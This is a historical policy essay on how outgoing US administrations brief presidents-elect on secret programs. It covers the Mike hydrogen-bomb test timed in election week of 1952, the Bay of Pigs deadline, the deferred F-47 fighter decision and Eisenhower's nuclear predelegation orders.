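Aides need separate permission to receive intelligence briefings. In 2008 the director of national intelligence, Mike McConnell, had no authority to admit some of Obama's chief advisers to Obama's first briefing. To avoid a repeat, the White House approved a written list of posts in October 2016. People chosen for those posts could read the President's Daily Brief before the Senate confirmed them.

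By the end of Obama's term, the staff produced three versions of the President's Daily Brief. Only the president and ten others received the fullest version, which contained sensitive operational information. The next version down left out the CIA's covert action and the Defense Department's compartmented programs. Trump's briefer told him in November 2016 that he would receive exactly what Obama received, so a secret program could in principle have come up. But the Daily Brief covers new developments in the world each morning, so a program with no recent developments may not appear for months.

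### Secret operations

Covert actions are operations abroad in which the government hides its role. Intelligence officials have never agreed on when to explain these to a new president, Helgerson reports, so practice has varied. Some prefer to wait until the new administration has settled in, unless something urgent is happening. Others say nobody can predict what a president will face on his first day, so he should at least know in advance that each program exists.

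| President-elect | Briefing on covert or other sensitive operations before taking office |
|---|---|
| Kennedy | Yes, in November 1960, including the plan for Cuba |
| Nixon | No |
| Carter | Yes, on 19 November 1976 |
| Reagan | Yes, during the transition |
| George H. W. Bush | Already informed as vice president |
| Clinton | No |
| George W. Bush | Yes, on 11 January 2001 |
| Obama | Yes, in early December 2008 |
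| Trump (2016) | No |

Robert Gates, the outgoing CIA director, had one session with Clinton and chose to spend it on foreign affairs. On 7 December 2016, the CIA's deputy director briefed Vice President-elect Mike Pence and Michael Flynn, the incoming national security advisor, on all covert programs. Trump himself heard nothing about them until several weeks after his inauguration.

These briefings cover the work of the CIA. They don't regularly cover weapons that the Pentagon or the Energy Department is developing, so someone in that department has to raise them separately. Eisenhower, for example, heard about the first hydrogen device from the Atomic Energy Commission.

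### What the law requires

Congress passed the Presidential Transition Act in 1963 to pay for the offices, staff and travel that presidents-elect had until then financed privately. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings, provides this support to the "apparent successful candidates". Under the original Act, the head of the GSA had to determine who they were, a step that became known as ascertainment. The Act urged officials to avoid disruption during a change of president, but it did not require them to reveal secret programs.

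Later amendments mostly moved transition work earlier. A 2000 amendment provided for orientation sessions for future appointees. Since 2010, presidential nominees have been able to get office space and other help before the election. A law Obama signed in 2016 requires the White House and agencies to set up transition councils six months before election day. Under the version in force since 2020, each campaign should sign an agreement with the GSA by 1 September, and one with the White House on access to agencies by 1 October.

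The most important provision for secret programs requires outgoing officials to prepare a "detailed classified, compartmented summary" for the president-elect and deliver it as soon as possible after the election. The summary must cover specific operational threats to national security, major military or covert operations, and pending decisions on the possible use of military force. The requirement dates from the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, in which Congress took up proposals from the 9/11 Commission. The commission had found that the disputed 2000 election cut the normal transition in half and slowed the appointment of senior officials. The act also lets presidential nominees submit names for security clearance before the election, so that investigators can finish, as far as practicable, by the day after it.

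Many secret programs fall outside these categories. A weapon still in development is not a threat or an operation, and officials may not consider any decision about its use to be pending. If the law had existed in November 1944, it would not have clearly entitled a newly elected president to hear about the atomic bomb, which was still eight months from its first test. The law also leaves the outgoing administration to judge what counts as "major". Stimson and Groves considered the use of the bomb settled, and officials who think this way could leave out the decision a successor would most want to reopen.

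| What the incoming side receives | Who decides | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Briefings for nominees | Sitting president | Custom |
| President's Daily Brief for the winner | Sitting president | Custom |
| Offices, money and services | GSA, under rules set by Congress | Law |
| Early clearance checks for transition staff | Nominees submit names and agencies investigate | Law |
| Summary of threats, major operations and pending decisions on force | Outgoing officials write it | Law |
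| Full briefing on covert action | Sitting president and intelligence chiefs | Custom |
| Secret weapons programs outside the summary | Sitting president | Discretion |

The Act also applies only to elections. It does nothing for a vice president who takes over because a president has died or resigned.

### Nixon, Carter and Trump

Even a well-organized briefing can go unread. In November 1968 the CIA built a secure office for Richard Nixon's team in the basement of his New York campaign headquarters. Every day its officers delivered a sealed envelope for the president-elect to his secretary, Rose Mary Woods. Helgerson calls this the most elaborate support any president-elect had received up to then. But on 18 December the officers learned that Woods had been "stockpiling" the envelopes unopened, so Nixon had read none of them for a month.

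Nixon blamed the CIA for his defeat in 1960 and preferred to get intelligence through Henry Kissinger, his choice for national security advisor. Kissinger used the CIA's work heavily and passed much of it on to Nixon, but he ordered that Nixon receive no national intelligence estimates, which are the joint judgments of all the intelligence agencies. Kissinger therefore decided which secrets reached Nixon through this channel.

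Carter wanted as much information as he could get. He asked for briefings before his party had nominated him, and the first full session, on 28 July 1976, ran for six hours without a break. His staff sent 44 questions in advance of the second. Carter later explained that he had wanted to avoid "any inadvertent mistake" that might complicate arms talks with the Soviet Union for Ford or himself.

On 19 November George H. W. Bush, then the CIA director, met Carter and Vice President-elect Walter Mondale at Carter's house and described more than a dozen sensitive programs and issues. Carter asked no questions and made almost no comment, which puzzled Bush. Many of the programs for collecting intelligence made Carter uncomfortable, and he ordered some of them stopped within weeks of taking office. The early briefing had given him two months to think about them, but the intelligence officers had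 no warning of his decision because he had not told them what he thought.

When the 2016 transition began, Trump had no experience in government or the armed forces, and he openly doubted the competence of the intelligence agencies. He received 14 briefings in ten weeks. His briefer, Ted Gistaro, told Helgerson that Trump "touched" the Daily Brief but "doesn't really read anything." Trump preferred to listen, look at maps and charts, and talk. Clapper thought an hour with him might include eight or nine minutes of real discussion of intelligence. But Trump engaged with subjects that interested him. After a specialist briefing on North Korea, he asked for another and got it a week later.

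Trump's relations with the intelligence agencies became much worse in January 2017, when they reported that Russia had interfered in the election. After the press published a file of unproven allegations about him, he spent ten minutes of his next briefing complaining that the agencies were out to destroy him. The briefings continued, but a president-elect who distrusts his briefers has little reason to believe them when they say that a program is working or that stopping it would be too dangerous.

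### Johnson in 1963 and Ford in 1974

Lyndon Johnson had been vice president for nearly three years when John Kennedy's assassination made him president on 22 November 1963, but he had never heard of the President's Intelligence Checklist. This was the CIA's daily report to Kennedy and the forerunner of the President's Daily Brief. The secretaries of state and defense received it, but Johnson's office got a less sensitive bulletin. Early in the administration, Kennedy's intelligence assistant, Bromley Smith, had ordered that Johnson was to see the Checklist "under no circumstances". Helgerson attributes this to the old rivalry between Kennedy and Johnson.

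The morning after Kennedy's assassination, John McCone, the CIA director, had his assistant tell Johnson's secretary that he would give the president "the regular morning intelligence briefing". McCone had invented this routine to get a meeting with Johnson, and he briefed him for 15 minutes in the White House basement. His staff had quietly added background to that day's Checklist to help Johnson catch up.

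McCone then saw Johnson almost daily for two or three weeks and told him about covert operations and secret methods of collecting intelligence. One program was a very fast spy plane, which became known as the SR-71. The secretaries of state and defense had urged Kennedy to announce the aircraft's existence, and he had been inclined to agree. Within weeks of hearing about the program, and mostly on McCone's advice, Johnson put off the announcement and told McCone to get as many aircraft as possible built and deployed. Johnson made the program public the following February.

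Gerald Ford was much better prepared. In the spring of 1974, when Watergate made it likely that Nixon would have to leave office, CIA director William Colby decided to prepare Ford, who was then vice president. "We didn't want another situation like when Truman was unaware of the Manhattan project," Colby recalled. Ford visited the CIA on 12 June, and from 1 July an officer brought him the Daily Brief every morning. Nobody told Kissinger, who was reportedly furious when he found out.

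At the June visit Ford heard in detail about the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship built to lift a sunken Soviet submarine from the floor of the Pacific under cover of deep-sea mining. He became president on 9 August. On his second morning in office, Kissinger, Colby and two others told him the ship was in position and ready to lower its claws. Ford did not know how the Soviet Union would react, but he thought the possible gain justified the risk. The submarine broke apart during the lift, and part of it was lost.

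Like Truman, Ford took office when an operation was nearly ready, but he had known about it for two months because Colby took the initiative and a scandal gave months of warning. Johnson had no such help, even though he had been vice president more than ten times as long as Truman. The two cases suggest that a vice president's knowledge depends more on the attitude of the people around the president than on time in the job, and nothing in transition law has changed that.

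### Overload and delay

New officials can also receive too much information. Hatch writes in his account of how the NSA prepared for the change of administration in 2000 and 2001 that they get "bombarded". Once they take office, urgent problems leave little time for background, so every agency tries to reach them first. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, had worked on the Air Force's transition team in 1988. He joked that the team had "killed most of the forest land in the eastern United States" to produce papers that often never reached the senior people.

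Hayden's own team made mistakes too. Its first visitor from the Defense Department's transition team, Ambassador Gail Schoettler, said afterward that she had not understood much of what she heard and did not know why the NSA had picked those subjects. Hayden's team then cut the jargon and told its briefers exactly which points to make. It had already reduced its message to five themes, later six, and printed them on a pocket card for senior staff. The team had started almost from nothing because nobody could find any written record of how the NSA had handled earlier transitions.

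The NSA did not fully apply this lesson. Its 2009 transition book for Obama's team was 289 pages long and included detailed purchasing plans, staff numbers for regional centers and biographies of more than 30 agency officials. Even if such a book contained the two or three decisions that needed a president-elect's attention, he would be unlikely to find them.

George W. Bush's National Security Council staff, led by national security advisor Stephen Hadley, tried a different approach in the same transition. It wrote 40 memoranda for Obama's team, most of which Hadley and three colleagues published in 2023 in *Hand-Off*. Each memorandum covered one country or problem and described what the administration had found in 2001, what it had tried, what the results were and what remained to be done. Forty memoranda are still a lot to read, but a new official could learn the reasoning behind a policy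 from the one on their subject, which an agency's description of itself seldom provides. The memoranda gave the Bush team's view of its own record, so they were more reliable about what it had intended than about whether it had been right.

Delay did more damage in 2020. News organizations declared Joe Biden the winner on 7 November, but Trump was contesting the result, and Emily Murphy, the head of the GSA, did not make the formal ascertainment until 23 November. The White House approved the Daily Brief for Biden the next day, and he received his first one on 30 November, 51 days before his inauguration. Trump could have approved the briefings earlier, as Clinton did for Bush in 2000. Ascertainment did not guarantee cooperation. In late December Biden complained that political appointees at the Pentagon were still blocking his team.

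Under a law Congress passed in December 2022, the GSA no longer has to name a winner before transition support can begin. If more than one candidate has not conceded five days after the election, each gets support until the result is clear under the law's tests. This solves the problem of offices and funds, but it doesn't oblige a president to share compartmented secrets with two rival claimants, and the president would have good reason to withhold them.

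The first transition under the 2022 rules was delayed because the winning side was slow to sign the transition agreements. Trump's campaign missed both of the 2024 deadlines, and his team never signed the GSA agreement, which would have limited the size of private donations and required the team to disclose its donors. It signed an agreement with the White House on 26 November, three weeks after he won, and one with the Justice Department on background checks a week later. Until both were signed, his staff could not start regular work inside the agencies or get clearances through the usual channel. Trump himself needed no clearance and knew the programs of his first term, but neither he nor most of the people he was about to appoint had such knowledge of programs begun after January 2021. The 2022 rules will apply again in 2028 unless Congress amends them, and they still give an outgoing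 president no way to make the winner sign.

### How early to tell

Briefings before an election carry political risks. In the 1960 debates, both Kennedy and Nixon cited intelligence findings about Soviet strength. They gave away no specific secrets, but Kennedy used the material to accuse the administration of allowing a "missile gap". Nixon held this against the CIA for years. In September 2016, Trump said on television that he could tell from his briefers' "body language" that they were unhappy with Obama's policies. Reporters then tried to find out what had happened at his briefings.

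That summer Paul Ryan, the Republican speaker of the House, asked Clapper to withhold classified briefings from Hillary Clinton because of her careless handling of secret emails. Some of Trump's opponents wanted him excluded for his impulsive public remarks. Clapper refused to bar either candidate. "It is not my call who gets briefed," he told Helgerson, since the voters decide. This rule works well for a survey of foreign affairs, which officials can write with the risk of a leak in mind, but less well for a secret weapons program. Briefing both nominees would give the secret to someone who will soon lose and return to private life, and it would put both under pressure to use it against each other during the campaign.

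The case for waiting is much weaker after the election. Only one person needs to know, and that person will be entitled to everything on 20 January, so waiting protects the secret for eleven weeks at most and deprives the new president of that time to prepare. Officials need only a few minutes to tell the president-elect that a program exists, who runs it and when its next decision is due, and the president-elect can then ask for more. A full account of every program can wait, since a president-elect who is choosing a cabinet cannot absorb one.

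## Decisions that fall due around an election

When a test, an operation or a contract in a secret program falls due around an election, the outgoing president can go ahead on schedule, postpone it, or leave the decision to the next president.

An outgoing president who postpones a step until after the inauguration leaves the decision to the successor, who may inherit a plan that is ready to carry out and people who expect to carry it out. If the new date falls before the inauguration, the outgoing president still decides.

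Truman's administration faced this choice in 1952, when the first test of a hydrogen bomb was due three days before the election.

### A test in election week

An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear bomb, uses an atomic explosion to fuse hydrogen atoms, and its power has no fixed upper limit. Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, five months after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. By 1952 the Los Alamos laboratory had a device, code-named Mike, ready to test at Enewetak, an atoll in the Pacific.

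Mike was 20 feet high and weighed 82 tons, according to Hewlett and Holl's official history, *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission 1952-1960*. No bomber could carry it. It was meant to test whether fusion would work, and a weapon that an aircraft could deliver was at least a year away.

The date was 1 November at Enewetak and 31 October in Washington. Americans would vote on 4 November. Officials do not seem to have considered the election when they chose the date. Eugene Zuckert was one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that ran the nuclear program. He said in *Eugene Zuckert Oral History Interview* (Hess, 1972) that "somebody set up the date, or everybody agreed on the date", and that the clash with the election occurred to him only later.

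### The case for waiting until 1953

In April 1952 Secretary of State Dean Acheson set up a panel of consultants on disarmament. Its chairman was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war and opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949. The other members were Vannevar Bush, the wartime science administrator; Allen Dulles, deputy director of the CIA; John Dickey, president of Dartmouth College; and Joseph Johnson of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

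The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record that on 6 May Bush suggested the United States could promise not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union promised the same. The Soviet government had always refused to let inspectors in, but this agreement would not need them, because the United States could detect a large explosion from outside Soviet territory, as it had with the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. Bush offered the idea as an illustration, not a firm proposal. John Ferguson, a State Department planner, doubted that it would be useful. American policy was that inspection had to come first in any disarmament agreement, and a pledge without inspection would suggest that it was not essential.

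The panel nevertheless proposed postponing the Mike test, and sent Acheson a report on this in early September. Its members argued that a successful test would prove to the Soviet Union that a hydrogen bomb was possible and push it to work harder on its own. Soviet scientists might also collect debris and find clues to the design. Even if both sides built the weapon, the United States might come off worse, because it and its allies had more targets suited to such a large bomb. The panel also argued that the American lead in atomic bombs was big enough for the country to wait to see whether a ban was possible.

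Bush also told Acheson in person that it would be improper to hold the test just before an election, because the next administration would have to live in a more dangerous world without having had any say in creating it. He thought the test would destroy the best chance of preventing that world.

These two arguments are much stronger together. A rule against doing anything important near an election would paralyze the government every four years, but the successor's lack of a say becomes a serious objection when nobody can undo the step. After the Mike test, a new president could still cancel the hydrogen bomb, but he could no longer offer the Soviet Union a ban on a weapon that neither side had shown to be possible.

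Paul Nitze, who ran policy planning at the State Department, gave Acheson the main reply. He argued that if a ban helped the United States, the Soviet Union would use it to catch up in the laboratory and then break it by testing first. Detection from outside might not always work, and if it stopped working, the Soviet government would never accept inspectors. Nitze also thought that an American lead in hydrogen bombs might frighten the Soviet Union into accepting a disarmament agreement.

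Nitze was right that a test ban would leave design work untouched, so a country could prepare in secret and then test without warning. The disagreement was about how much the United States would lose if that happened. The physicist Herbert York later compared the tests that the United States and the Soviet Union carried out. McGeorge Bundy, who had been the panel's secretary, summarized York's conclusion in The New York Review of Books in 1982: even if the United States had done no work on the hydrogen bomb until the first Soviet thermonuclear test, it would have had plenty of time to match the Soviet program. York was writing about the decision of 1950, but his argument applies even better to a delay of a few months in 1952. By then the United States had a finished device. It was also about to test an ordinary atomic bomb of 500 kilotons, more powerful than the thermonuclear device that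 the Soviet Union exploded in August 1953.

But York, unlike Acheson, knew the Soviet timetable. Bundy found the argument convincing technically but not politically, since no president could have survived the charge of letting the Soviet Union get ahead.

The proposal never reached the president. According to a memorandum of 5 September 1952 in the Truman Library, the panel had become so nervous that its members wanted to ask Acheson whether they should write a report at all, since it might leak, and whether they should stop work until the new administration arrived. Acheson agreed to see Oppenheimer and Dickey, but first he asked Nitze, Ferguson and his atomic energy adviser, Gordon Arneson, to explain why "a standstill at this juncture would not be good". At a National Security Council meeting in October, Acheson and Secretary of Defense Robert Lovett quickly rejected the proposal, and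 Lovett suggested destroying the papers.

Truman went ahead with the test without hearing the argument that the next president should make the decision, because his cabinet officers had rejected it on his behalf. He would almost certainly have rejected it too.

### The case for waiting two weeks

Other people wanted a much shorter delay. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had opposed the hydrogen bomb and then helped to build it, wanted the test to wait until at least 5 November, and preferably until the 15th. He made this case to Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, in a letter of 9 September, published in *Bethe argues against the MIKE test (1952)* (Wellerstein, 2012).

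Bethe trusted both candidates but not everyone else who was campaigning. He expected news of the test to get out, and thought that members of Congress or newspaper columnists might then use it in the last days of the race. He could not predict which party would gain. He worried more that campaign speeches might persuade voters that the country was now invincible and could risk a major war. Officials would find this belief hard to correct because their best arguments were secret. The same speeches would also frighten Western Europe. By contrast, he wrote, delaying the test by two weeks or a month would have an "almost unnoticeable" effect on the laboratory's program.

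Zuckert had a narrower worry, that people would accuse Truman of playing politics with the test. He told Dean, who took the matter to the president. By Zuckert's account, Dean came back and said that Truman agreed, then added, "You go out there and see if you can get that shot stopped."

Truman did not want to order the delay himself, but he made it known that he would be content if a technical reason for it came up. Zuckert flew to Enewetak and spent several days looking for one. The others eventually left the decision to him. Around the day before the test, he looked at the weather predictions and let the test go ahead.

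Arneson (1952) noted in *Memorandum for the File* that the weather around Enewetak was quite uncertain at that time of year and that the exact timing would depend on it. This was a reason not to pass up a suitable day. Bethe, though, had thought that a later date would only slightly increase the risk of bad weather.

Bundy tells the story differently in his New York Review of Books essay, where he says that Truman saw the suggestion of waiting until after the election as an attempt to let politics affect national security. Zuckert was closer to the events, but he was speaking 19 years later and had Truman's words only from Dean. Both accounts can be true. Truman may have disliked the timing and also felt that an order to change it would itself be a political act. A technical reason for delay would have spared him from giving such an order. The drawback was that the timing then depended on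 a weather forecast, even though the reasons for changing it concerned elections and foreign policy.

Mike exploded on schedule with a force of 10.4 megatons (million tons of TNT). Officials had expected about five. *The Ivy MIKE leak* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how reporters from *Time* and *Life* were asking about a hydrogen bomb within hours. Dean asked the FBI to find the source. But the newspapers printed nothing until 7 November, three days after Eisenhower won, which Wellerstein attributes to restraint by the journalists who knew. The harm that Bethe feared did not happen, though the administration had done little to prevent it.

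### How Eisenhower learned about Mike

On 24 October Arneson told British and Canadian officials that two tests would begin early in November, but did not hint at what kind they were. Eisenhower heard officially only after the election. On 6 November Truman told Dean to inform Eisenhower immediately, and Dean wrote the letter the next day. It took another four days to arrive, because somebody had to carry it by hand to the Augusta National Golf Club in Georgia, where Eisenhower was on vacation. By then the Associated Press had published a story hinting at a hydrogen bomb test.

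The messenger was Roy Snapp, the commission's secretary, who reached the club on the morning of 11 November after fog had diverted his plane to another state. Hewlett and Holl base their account on the memorandum he wrote afterward. Snapp waited in the manager's office, with golfers joking outside two open doors and a pistol under his jacket to protect the letter. When Eisenhower came in, he first talked about a proposal for private nuclear reactors from the head of the Monsanto chemical company, and then read the letter.

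Dean reported that the United States had "detonated the first full-scale thermonuclear device", with a yield of roughly 10 megatons. He wrote that Elugelab, the island where the device had stood, "is missing", and that an underwater crater about 1,500 yards across had replaced it. The first test of a deliverable weapon was probably a year away.

Eisenhower supported the research, but he was troubled and saw no need "for us to build enough destructive power to destroy everything". He also worried that some junior officer might decide that nuclear weapons could be used like any others. He wanted more secrecy than the commission, which planned to say after the test series that the tests had included "experiments contributing to thermonuclear weapons research". He objected to telling the Russians anything, but relented when Snapp assured him that the commission had used the same words in 1951.

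The letter also offered him a top secret report on the nuclear stockpile, the commission's work and its current problems. Eisenhower wanted the information but had nowhere to keep a classified document until he moved into the White House. He asked the commissioners to brief him in person instead, preferably in New York, because being seen in Washington before the inauguration would be awkward. Snapp burned the letter right after the meeting.

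The full briefing took place at the Commodore Hotel in New York on 19 November. The official history gives the date as the 20th in its text, but its notes cite a commissioner's record of the meeting dated the 19th. The 19th was also a Wednesday, the day Snapp was preparing for.

The commission's staff had heard that Eisenhower liked short, graphic presentations, so they put the main facts on large poster cards. One card compared the commission's budget for fiscal year 1953, $4.1 billion, with the Defense Department's $52.1 billion. It also showed the explosive power of the stockpile in 1945 and 1952, with projections for 1956 and 1966. A reader could see at a glance how cheap nuclear weapons were becoming. The staff considered Mike so sensitive that its card gave only the height, diameter and weight.

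This was a much better introduction than Truman had received in 1945. Eisenhower had two months to think before he took office, and the commission had adapted the material to the way he liked to learn. But it came from the people who ran the program, as Truman's had. The day after the inauguration, Congressman Carl Durham told Eisenhower about a long study by the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the program in Congress. The study accused the commission of stalling on the hydrogen bomb. According to Hewlett and Holl, the new president could not have suspected that leading nuclear scientists were so deeply divided.

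Oppenheimer's panel finished its work in January 1953 with a broader report on armaments. The test it had wanted to postpone had taken place two months earlier. Eisenhower was more receptive to the panel than Truman had been. He liked the report's call for more openness with the public about nuclear weapons and asked his National Security Council staff to read it.

### An invasion with a deadline

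Eight years later, Eisenhower was the outgoing president. The pending decision concerned an operation rather than a weapon, so the comparison with Mike is imperfect. But the case shows how preparations can narrow a successor's choice even when the outgoing president leaves the final decision open.

On 17 March 1960 Eisenhower approved a secret CIA program against Fidel Castro's government in Cuba. The CIA first planned to train small groups of Cuban exiles to infiltrate the country as guerrillas. On 4 November, four days before the election, CIA headquarters changed the plan to an invasion. It told the trainers in Guatemala to keep only about 60 men for guerrilla work and to prepare the rest for a landing from the sea and air.

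The subject had already come up in the campaign. In October, Kennedy's staff issued a statement calling for more help to anti-Castro exiles. Vice President Nixon knew about the secret program and supported it. To protect it, he called Kennedy's proposal dangerously irresponsible in their last televised debate. In a 1962 book, Nixon accused Kennedy of having used a classified briefing. Allen Dulles, who was CIA director during the campaign, denied it.

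Dulles and Richard Bissell, who ran the operation, described the plan to Kennedy in Palm Beach on 18 November. Kennedy did not commit himself. On 19 January, the day before the inauguration, Eisenhower told him that the United States should help the exiles as much as it could, and recommended continuing and speeding up the effort. Eisenhower later insisted that he had left Kennedy a program for training exiles and no invasion plan. He had never ordered a landing, but the CIA was preparing one.

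Kennedy had the power to cancel the operation, and he kept it until the day before the landing. But every week of waiting made cancellation and delay look worse:

- Guatemala's president wanted the exiles out of his country by the end of April.
- The rainy season was approaching.
- Castro's army was growing stronger, and the CIA expected him to receive Soviet jet fighters.
- The exiles were restless, and the CIA doubted that it could hold them together much beyond early April.

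If Kennedy called off the invasion, more than a thousand armed and angry men would go home and tell everyone he had lost his nerve. Dulles called this the "disposal problem".

Some of these pressures came from outside, but the CIA had created others by gathering a brigade of about 1,400 men in a foreign country that could not host them for long. A few dozen guerrillas could have waited for a new president to study the plan, which a force of that size could not do.

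The deadline also affected how Kennedy changed the plan. On 11 March he rejected a daylight landing near the town of Trinidad as too conspicuous and asked for something quieter. The CIA's planners took about four days to find another site, the Bay of Pigs. Trinidad was close to mountains where the men could escape if the landing failed. Swamps surrounded the Bay of Pigs, which was about 80 miles from the mountains. Kennedy and several of his advisers do not seem to have understood that the men could no longer escape that way.

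The exiles landed on 17 April 1961, 87 days after the inauguration. Kennedy had canceled a second round of air strikes the evening before. Within three days Castro's forces had defeated the brigade, killing more than 100 men and capturing over 1,100. More air support might have helped the brigade hold the beachhead longer, but 1,400 men probably could not have defeated Castro's army without American troops, which Kennedy had ruled out.

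Eisenhower could have given his successor a freer choice by keeping the exile force small until January. He could also have told the CIA to work out what cancelling the invasion would involve, including where the exiles would go. Because there was no such plan, Kennedy had a detailed proposal for invading but only a list of the embarrassments that cancelling would cause.

### A fighter left to the next administration

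In 2024 the Air Force left a large decision about its Next Generation Air Dominance program to the incoming president. The program was to produce a successor to the F-22 fighter. The government acknowledged the program but kept most of it secret. In 2020 an official revealed that a full-size demonstrator had already flown.

Frank Kendall, the secretary of the Air Force, had planned to choose a company in 2024 to develop the aircraft. He paused the program that summer because each fighter might cost about three times as much as an F-35, and because he wanted to check whether the design still suited the threat from China. Outside reviewers, including former Air Force chiefs of staff, supported building a crewed fighter. But Kendall did not have enough money for both the fighter and other needs, such as defending air bases against missiles.

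On 5 December 2024, a month after Trump won the election, the Air Force announced that Kendall would leave the decision to the next administration. It extended the contracts for developing the technology and asked the companies to update their proposals to allow for the delay. The new president could therefore pick a winner, change the requirements or end the program without first restarting the competition.

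On 21 March 2025, 60 days after taking office and 106 days after the deferral, Trump announced that Boeing had beaten Lockheed Martin and would build the aircraft. The Air Force said the number in the fighter's name, F-47, honored a Second World War fighter, its own founding in 1947 and Trump, the 47th president.

The deferral did little visible damage. The companies kept working, and a few months mattered little for an aircraft that would take years to enter service and might fly for decades. On 26 December 2024, three weeks after the announcement, videos appeared showing two new Chinese combat aircraft in flight. The videos increased the pressure for a decision, but an earlier American contract would not have affected aircraft that China had already built.

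Democratic principle was only part of Kendall's reason for deferring the decision. He could not fit the program into his budget, and deferring left the new administration to find the money. Trump's team was also not entirely new when he made his decision. The Senate did not confirm his Air Force secretary until May, and the service's top officer, General David Allvin, was a holdover who strongly supported the aircraft. Trump had a real choice, but much of the advice came from people who had long wanted the aircraft built.

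### Which decisions can wait

Four questions separate these cases.

| | Mike test, 1952 | Cuban invasion, 1961 | Fighter contract, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could a later president undo the step? | No | Only until the landing | Yes, at a price |
| What would delay cost? | Almost nothing for two weeks, more for several months | A good deal, and more each week | A few months in a program lasting decades |
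| What might a rival do meanwhile? | Test first, or agree to a ban | Strengthen Cuba's forces | Continue its own aircraft |
| Who might gain politically? | Unclear | Whichever candidate looked tougher on Castro | The president who announced the winner |

Officials should give the most weight to whether a successor can undo the step, because money and effort can make up for most other mistakes. A government can cancel a fighter contract, pay the penalties and start again, but once it has tested a hydrogen bomb, its rivals will know that such a bomb works. Officials should also be exact about what is irreversible. The Mike test ended the chance of a ban agreed before either side had tested. It did not commit Eisenhower to a stockpile of hydrogen bombs, and the Soviet Union seems to have learned little about the design from the debris. The case for delaying the test was therefore only as strong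 as the case for seeking that ban.

Bundy thought a great opportunity might have been missed, but he did not claim that Stalin would have accepted a ban. Stalin died in March 1953, so postponing the test would have given new leaders in both countries a chance to consider one. Nobody in Washington could have foreseen his death, and his successors continued work on their own hydrogen bomb.

Estimates of the harm from delay need checking, because the people best able to make them usually want to go ahead. Bethe's letter was valuable because he worked on the hydrogen bomb and knew the schedule, yet had no wish to hurry. Kennedy needed someone similar to tell him which deadlines came from Castro or the weather and which the CIA had set for itself.

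Any delay gives a rival time, so officials have to ask how far ahead the country would still be if the rival moved first. In 1952 the United States had a large lead in atomic bombs, which limited the danger from a short delay. Kennedy had less room to delay, since a few Soviet jets could destroy the exiles' old bombers and ships.

Political advantage is a poor reason to go ahead or to wait, and either choice can look partisan close to an election. The problem is much easier to avoid when the schedule is being set. If the commission had chosen 15 November 1952 at the start, nobody would have needed to search for a technical excuse. The test would also have come after the election, when it was clear who would inherit its results. Truman could have sent Snapp to Augusta before the explosion and asked Eisenhower whether he objected. Nothing Eisenhower said on 11 November suggests he would have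 tried to stop the test, but he could have asked for a delay while Truman could still grant one.

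## Standing orders: permission to use nuclear weapons

A standing order stays in force if a new president does nothing, whereas a test or a landing is set for a particular date, when somebody has to let it go ahead.

Kennedy inherited two such arrangements from Eisenhower. One let a few senior commanders use nuclear weapons on their own authority if they could not reach the president in time. The other was a plan for nuclear war that the Pentagon had approved seven weeks before the inauguration. Carrying out the plan still required an order from the president, but it settled in advance what the armed forces would do when the order came.

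### Eisenhower's advance permission

Predelegation began in the mid-1950s, when Eisenhower gave commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons to defend American territory against air attack. On 22 May 1957 he issued a broader authorization, with guidelines for using nuclear weapons in other emergencies. Commanders still needed detailed instructions, and officials from the State and Defense Departments took until late 1959 to write a version he would approve.

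Eisenhower caused part of the delay by repeatedly tightening the wording. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, describes a June 1958 meeting where Eisenhower objected that giving this authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". That December he worried that senior commanders might pass the authority down, for example to the head of the Seventh Army in Europe, and wanted nobody to do so without his specific approval. In November 1959 he told Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defense, to meet the commanders and make sure they were of "one mind" about what the instructions meant. The surviving copy has revisions dated from 28 January 1959 to 12 May 1960, eight months before he left office.

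The commanders who held the permission included the heads of the European Command, the Atlantic Command and the Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and missiles. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles feared that allied governments would hear about the instructions and try to restrict the use of the weapons, or even expel American forces. Eisenhower responded by limiting the instructions to six or seven top commanders, each of whom would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

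Four kinds of attack could bring the permission into effect:

- a submarine launching missiles at the United States;
- a nuclear attack on the United States itself;
- an attack from the air on a major American force;
- a major assault by Soviet or Chinese forces on foreign territory that major American forces occupied.

Even then, a commander could act without an order only if there was no time or no way to reach the president. The permission was "effective only until it is possible" to communicate with the president or a lawful substitute.

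The instructions mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on American forces overseas. If Soviet tanks had overrun those forces in West Germany using only conventional weapons, the American commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war. Eisenhower had doubts about this but accepted it because NATO already planned to use nuclear weapons early in a large European war, and he did not expect Soviet leaders to start a war that would destroy them.

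### The meeting of 19 January 1961

Eisenhower met Kennedy the day before the inauguration and, after about fifteen minutes, called in his staff secretary, Brigadier General Andrew Goodpaster. Goodpaster wrote his account six days later, in the National Security Archive's *Memorandum for Record* (1961). When Goodpaster came in, Eisenhower had just telephoned for the evacuation helicopters to make a trial run, and the helicopters arrived in exactly five minutes.

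Goodpaster then opened the satchel that a military aide carried for the president, an early form of the nuclear football. It held a book of emergency documents ready for signature, such as one calling Congress into session. He explained how they fitted into Plan D-Minus, the government's plan for a national emergency. The satchel also held a separate document that would authorize the use of atomic weapons. Officials in later administrations thought some of the emergency decrees were "badly out of date" or "even illegal", according to the National Security Archive's *The Presidential "Football" From Eisenhower to George W. Bush* (2023).

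Next, Goodpaster showed Kennedy a book with the policy, instructions and controls for "existing advance authorizations for the use of atomic weapons". He explained its "great value" in preventing an enemy from catching the United States by surprise. He then described the plans for moving the president and his family to safety, and an agreement that Nixon would become acting head of government if Eisenhower was temporarily unable to serve. He also explained how the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, would contact the president in an emergency.

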